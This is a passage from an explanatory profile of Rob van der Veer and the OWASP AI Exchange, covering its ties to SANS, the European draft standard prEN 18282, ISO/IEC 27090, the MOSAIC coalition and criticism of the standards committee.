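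ISO, by contrast, sells its standards. A copy of ISO/IEC 5338 cost 181 Swiss francs in October 2026, according to Software Improvement Group's *ISO standards for AI* (2024), and buyers need written permission to post it, even on a company intranet. A licence that required others to keep the text free would conflict with those sales. CC0 avoids the conflict, but volunteers may then find their own sentences behind a paywall. Van der Veer calls the approach altruistic and expects it to align the competing frameworks, which would make life simpler for every organisation.

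The licence also makes it hard for outsiders to see how much a committee has borrowed from the Exchange, because the committee does not have to acknowledge it.

### The liaison with CEN-CENELEC

At first, van der Veer himself was the link between OWASP and the European committee, where he represented the Netherlands in the cybersecurity group. Some people there did not take OWASP seriously because it is not an official standards body. He told the board about this in a May 2024 message, *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*.

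OWASP had applied for liaison status in January of that year, and the member countries approved it after six weeks. For about $700 a year per working group, OWASP could read the documents, join the meetings and propose text. Van der Veer said the committee would no longer see the material as "something that Rob and his team have been preparing", and that colleagues could accompany or replace him. At the start of July he was still waiting for confirmation that OWASP's signature had arrived. When the board decided to set up a project to coordinate such links, he asked to stay out of it to concentrate on the content.

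### SANS, and the number of contributors

The SANS Institute, a large American provider of security training, announced its partnership with the Exchange on 1 July 2025. In *SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls* (2025), the two promised to merge the Exchange's 200 pages with SANS's guidelines into one free set of controls, which SANS would also teach in its courses. Van der Veer said the Exchange already had the technical foundation and that SANS would help "bring it into the field".

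The Exchange has since grown to more than 300 pages. Van der Veer counted 35 experts in May 2024 and 50 in July, and the project now claims over 170 authors. Its list of contributors had 83 people from 25 countries as of November 2026. The larger figure probably counts everyone admitted to the authors' group, whether or not they have written anything. Twelve of the 83 are listed only for reviewing the draft European standard in the summer of 2026, and others only for small corrections. The list still shows a group effort, since people from several countries and companies are credited with whole sections on testing and on attacks against machine learning.

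### The other OWASP project

OWASP has a second flagship project on AI security, the GenAI Security Project, which is easy to confuse with the Exchange. It covers generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, and publishes its own documents, the best known of which is a top ten list of risks for large language models. In October 2024, OWASP (2024) announced several more from the project, including one on deepfakes and one on setting up a centre of expertise in AI security.

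The Exchange is one continuous text that covers all kinds of AI and includes privacy. A bank whose fraud detector isn't generative AI would start there, while a team that wants a quick overview of its chatbot's risks would read the top ten. The two overlap on subjects such as data poisoning, and each refers to the other in places. Van der Veer has long complained that security has too many overlapping guides, and OWASP now has two for AI. The Exchange's leaders present their single text as the remedy for fragmentation. It does reduce contradictions, but a reader with one narrow question may prefer a short document to a chapter in a 300-page work.

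### Testing the claims of influence

The *AI Exchange Charter* states the project's aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", while the overview page informally calls the Exchange "the standard in AI security". The overview page also says the project contributed 70 pages each to prEN 18282 and ISO/IEC 27090, the European and international standards on AI security.

The best outside evidence comes from the SANS Institute. Its *Critical AI Security Guidelines* state that SANS developed them in alignment with the Exchange, and their eight categories closely match the Exchange's overview. The partnership announcement had mentioned six domains, so SANS seems to have moved towards the Exchange's structure. SANS is a partner, but it had its own guidelines and didn't need to change them. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, is not among the collaborators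 listed on the home page of OWASP's *AI Exchange*. But its page *Data poisoning*, part of a draft certification for AI security, names the Exchange as a source alongside ENISA and the European standards body ETSI. This shows that HITRUST consulted the Exchange, but not how much of its material HITRUST used.

The figures for the project's contributions to formal standards come only from the project itself, and most of the other evidence for those contributions comes from SIG and van der Veer. SANS also says in its announcement that the content feeds into the AI Act and ISO/IEC 27090, but the wording is nearly the same as on the Exchange's website, so it adds little evidence.

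Some of the claims were also premature. In his slides of 19 February 2024, Van der Veer listed CEN-CENELEC among the Exchange's "active liaisons", although the formal liaison was still incomplete, and wrote that the committee had adopted content "verbatim". A year later, in *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025), he told the board that the working group had approved the security standard and that it had gone out for consultation on 7 February 2025. The content the committee adopted in 2024 can therefore only have been part of a working draft. In the same message, he proposed a publicity campaign on the theme that OWASP "leads the way".

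The Exchange probably influenced both standards, since its founder worked in both groups and brought text that they were free to use. But this overlap weakens the project's claim to represent a consensus. Its leaders cite its agreement with the formal standards as a mark of authority, but the agreement exists partly because van der Veer and his colleagues contributed to both the Exchange and the standards. An outsider could measure the influence by comparing the standards with earlier, dated versions of the Exchange, which remain on GitHub.

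## Editing the European standard, and his posts in 2026

As of December 2026, Van der Veer still works for SIG. His other posts are in open projects and standards groups, where he can influence a text but rarely makes the final decision on it.

| Body | Role | Since | What he can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | Chief AI Officer | Between September 2024 and September 2025 | The direction of SIG's AI work, within the company's management |
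| OWASP AI Exchange | Founder and leader | October 2022 | The guide's content, with its other leaders |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, Working Group 5 | Co-editor of prEN 18282 | In the group by May 2024, co-editor by April 2026 | Proposed wording, but not whether the standard passes |
| ISO/IEC groups on 27090 and 27091 | Contributing expert | By early 2024 | Nothing alone; he can propose text |
| OpenCRE | Co-founder | By 2020 | The catalogue's design, with its other makers |
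| MOSAIC | Initiator, for the AI Exchange | April 2026 | Nothing in the members' own guidance |

He also teaches in the Chief AI Officer programme at the Abu Dhabi School of Management, according to his SANS Institute profile. EXIN says he worked on the exam for its AI security certificate and co-wrote a children's book about AI.

### What prEN 18282 asks of a company

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The dangers it lists are poisoned training data, tampered ready-made components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Like the supplier contracts that van der Veer had criticised years earlier, it doesn't define how much protection is enough.

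The committee wrote prEN 18282 to fill this gap. In the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the committee promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. The draft covers only attacks specific to AI and leaves the ordinary security of servers and networks to other standards. Makers of AI systems that aren't high-risk may use it too.

Suppose a company sells software that marks school exams, a high-risk use under the Act. A student discovers that one meaningless sentence full of learned words lifts a failing essay to a pass. The company first has to describe the circumstances in which schools use the software, then identify the weakness, the threat and the risk. After that it chooses measures. For this kind of attack, the draft has a heading for each of five types, which come from the Act. The measures below are invented:

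| Type | Possible measure for the exam software |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Train the model on padded essays that teachers have marked correctly |
| Detect | Flag any essay whose mark drops sharply when one sentence is removed |
| Respond | Send flagged essays to a teacher |
| Resolve | Retrain the model and mark the affected essays again |
| Control | Let a teacher decide every borderline case, so that a wrong mark can't settle the result |

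The company must also test the measures. The testers have to decide how much knowledge to assume the attacker has, because a student who sees only the marks is less dangerous than one who has a copy of the model. The company then compares the results with its acceptance criteria and documents all these steps.

The draft also makes a large exception for techniques that are "not reasonably attainable". The company may then use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This makes sense because some defences work only for certain models. But an auditor then has to judge the company's reasons case by case, which makes the criteria less objective than the committee promises.

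The main text covers threats to generative AI in about one page, without the five headings. That is short for a 2026 draft, though the definitions distinguish an instruction that a user types from one hidden in a document that the system reads. A non-binding annex recommends applying good software engineering to AI development, which van der Veer has long argued for.

The whole draft is about 55 pages long, including definitions and annexes, so the committee almost certainly shortened or left out much of the 70 pages that the Exchange says it contributed.

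### What a co-editor controls

The SANS Institute's profile describes van der Veer as an "elected co-editor". In a standards group, editors turn the members' decisions into text, propose wording and help to work through comments. Small wording choices can matter, because "shall" marks a requirement for companies that follow the standard, while "should" marks advice.

But he shares the editing, and the other experts can reject his wording. He doesn't appear to chair the work either. StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standards experts, lists Patrick Bezombes and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug as convenors and Marzia Bolpagni as chair on *Artificial intelligence*, its page about the draft.

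The national members, not the editor, decide whether the draft becomes a standard. Under the rules in CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, each member should first consult industry, authorities and civil society in its own country.

### From enquiry to publication

The public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment on a draft, began on 7 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry for the draft, lists the planned start as 27 August 2025, more than eight months earlier. People in Germany could comment until 15 July (DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026)). Danish Standards, which runs the working group's secretariat, and its Nordic counterparts held a webinar on 22 June to explain the draft and how to comment on it (SFS's *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026)).

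A European standard normally goes through a second, formal vote after the enquiry. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed the AI Act standards to skip this vote if the enquiry vote is positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). The boards also asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026.

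The drawback of this speed is that comments from the enquiry are not addressed until the next version. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the committee will start on that version immediately after publication. Until it is ready, companies may have to work with a text that the committee already knows has faults. The rule also makes the draft that the editors send out more important, because there may be no later round in which to correct it.

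It is unclear how the national bodies voted on prEN 18282. In June, iTeh Standards listed a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, which was set before the enquiry closed. In July, Luxembourg's standards office still listed the draft as under development (Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026)).

EN 18286, a quality management standard from the same committee, took about a year to get from the start of its enquiry to the Official Journal. It was about to enter its enquiry in October 2025, and CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*). On 19 October 2026 the European Commission announced that the standard's reference had appeared in the Official Journal (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). At the same pace, prEN 18282 would reach the Official Journal in about May 2027.

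That would be before the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect. They now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, after an amendment described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Companies would have about seven months to adapt to the standard before the first date, or less if the national bodies reject the draft or the Commission finds fault with it.

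### ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance

The international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 27090, came out first. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue gives the publication date as 14 October 2026 (ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026)). ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on a specialist website, also gives October.

ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so a company can't get a certificate for following it. It has about a page on each of at least a dozen kinds of attack, explaining how the attack works, what it can do to an organisation, and how to detect and limit it. The maker of the exam software could use the standard to learn about attacks it had not considered, but would turn to prEN 18282 for evidence that it complies with the AI Act.

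The European committee took its definition of data poisoning, with small changes, from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090. That standard draws on van der Veer's earlier one, ISO/IEC 5338, for the stages of an AI system's life.

The SANS Institute goes further in its profile, saying the Exchange "underpins" both security standards. The attacks in ISO/IEC 27090 closely match those in the Exchange, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. But researchers used most of these terms before either document existed, so the match alone doesn't show who borrowed from whom.

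ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate outside attacks and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. The criticism is fair if a company treats the standard as a complete guide to AI risk, because a data scientist who deletes the wrong training records can do as much damage as an attacker. The narrow scope is easier to defend if the company also follows general information security standards, which already cover staff and mistakes.

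The companion standard ISO/IEC 27091 covers privacy in AI systems. Van der Veer discussed it with Martin in the Redefining CyberSecurity interview. In January 2026 it was still a draft, and ISO27001security expected it to come out that year.

### MOSAIC

These two standards, SANS's guidelines and OWASP's two projects give a security team five places to look for advice on AI, and there are many more. Van der Veer had been trying to connect overlapping documents since his report for ENISA, and in 2026 he tried to bring together the organisations that write them.

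On 21 April the AI Exchange and SANS held an invitation-only forum in Arlington, near Washington. Van der Veer credits the idea of gathering everyone in one room to Shoshana Cox of the Exchange. In a single afternoon, the participants founded MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination. According to the SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), the founders were:

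- OWASP and SANS;
- NIST;
- the Cloud Security Alliance;
- the Center for Internet Security;
- the Coalition for Secure AI;
- the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

They agreed to exchange their plans on a shared platform, settle common definitions of terms like "safety", "security" and "risk", and write rules for admitting members. Any mature initiative on AI security may join. Members of the International Telecommunication Union attended the forum, but the founders do not include ISO or CEN-CENELEC, which publish the two standards van der Veer works on, so the group has no formal tie to either body.

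"Our job here is not to build another framework," he said in the announcement. He wants to connect the existing ones so that practitioners can use them. OWASP's *MOSAIC*, the project's GitHub page, makes the case at more length. It says that teams faced with overlapping advice and inconsistent terms have trouble choosing, combine approaches that don't fit together, or give up and "rely on hope".

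There is little evidence for this. SANS cites its own survey, in which 60 per cent of organisations reported that their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats, and 27 per cent reported breaches linked to such gaps. But a team can lack skills even when the guidance it follows doesn't conflict. Rob Lee, the chief AI officer of SANS, offers better support when he says that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect.

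prEN 18282 itself shows how terms come to differ. It defines risk, following the AI Act, by the probability and severity of harm. It then defines cybersecurity risk separately, following another EU law, by the probability and size of a loss or disruption. If attackers take the exam software offline for an hour, that is a disruption, but it may harm no student. A team could rate the same event as serious under one definition and minor under the other. MOSAIC can explain such differences, but it can't remove the ones that legislators have written into law.

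On 7 May van der Veer wrote to OWASP's board about the plan. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (van der Veer, 2026), he explained that at worst the project would produce a map of a few initiatives in a standard format and a list of issues to align, such as terminology. He would still call that "Great!" At best, many organisations would use it to find experts, align their work and speak with "one voice".

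He also asked the board to speed up the creation of an OWASP repository on GitHub. More than two weeks had passed since the forum, and he did not want another organisation to start one instead. He called it "OWASP's window of opportunity". Two rival platforms would have defeated the purpose of the project, and he plainly also wanted OWASP to be the host. Steve Springett, a board member, replied that OWASP's staff were already handling the request, and offered the board's help with publicity and introductions.

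MOSAIC's members described it in slightly different ways. Van der Veer told the board that it was "not a collective", although in the SANS announcement he had said that its members agreed to coordinate "as a collective". The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) calls it a coalition that will publish its own best practices, which could add to the documents MOSAIC was set up to sort. The Center also lists OWASP's AI Exchange and GenAI Security Project as separate members, which gives the two projects another place to settle their overlap.

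By June MOSAIC had a website, a roadmap, a contributor guide, notes from its first meeting and a repository with no published release. Its most useful tool was a trial version of a shared taxonomy built on OpenCRE, but the Exchange had brought that to the founding meeting. The Center for Internet Security had announced in May that the first results would concern terminology. It is unclear whether the members have since agreed on any definitions. So far, the project is closer to van der Veer's worst case than to his best, which is unsurprising after a few months.

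### Criticism of the European committee

In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that JTC 21 as a whole leans heavily towards the technology industry and that companies are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors. Of the 143 members it counted, 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies, 16 per cent were from academia and 9 per cent represented civil society, according to a summary, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The figures don't show whose proposals the committee accepted.

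Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, raised a more basic objection, telling Euronews (2025) that the Commission should not have left public policy to a private body, especially on fundamental rights and bias. His objection applies less directly to cybersecurity, where a committee needs people who know how attacks work. But the prEN 18282 committee also makes a political choice when it decides how much protection is enough and when a company may use a substitute.

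The Commission answered in January 2025 that all participants must follow a code of conduct that includes transparency, and that the committee reminds them of the code at the start of each meeting (European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025)). In July the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the committee's minutes and the experts' employers made public, and it wanted consultants to name their clients.

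The European Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers, without voting or drafting, and that it compares each finished standard with the law before citing it in the Official Journal. It can refuse to cite a weak standard, but it can't rewrite the technical content. It had also told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

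CEN and CENELEC defended their record in their statement on the October 2025 measures, saying that JTC 21 had attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small companies, academics and non-governmental organisations. The committee has a task group on inclusiveness, which runs workshops and surveys.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Two days later, her office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The critics still have a good point, because a reader of the finished text can't tell who shaped it.

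None of this criticism names van der Veer, but he co-edits the standard while leading the Exchange and working for SIG, which sells assessments and, through EXIN, a certificate in AI security. A strict standard could increase demand for these services, though most security companies that send experts to such committees could benefit in the same way.

His fellow experts, the vote of the national bodies and the Commission's review limit what he or any other editor can get into the standard. SIG's competitors are also free to use the Exchange's text. Van der Veer is open about his employer, and the announcement of MOSAIC lists his post at SIG alongside his work on the European standard. But the committee doesn't publish its minutes, so outsiders can't see which passages he proposed or whether anyone objected to them.
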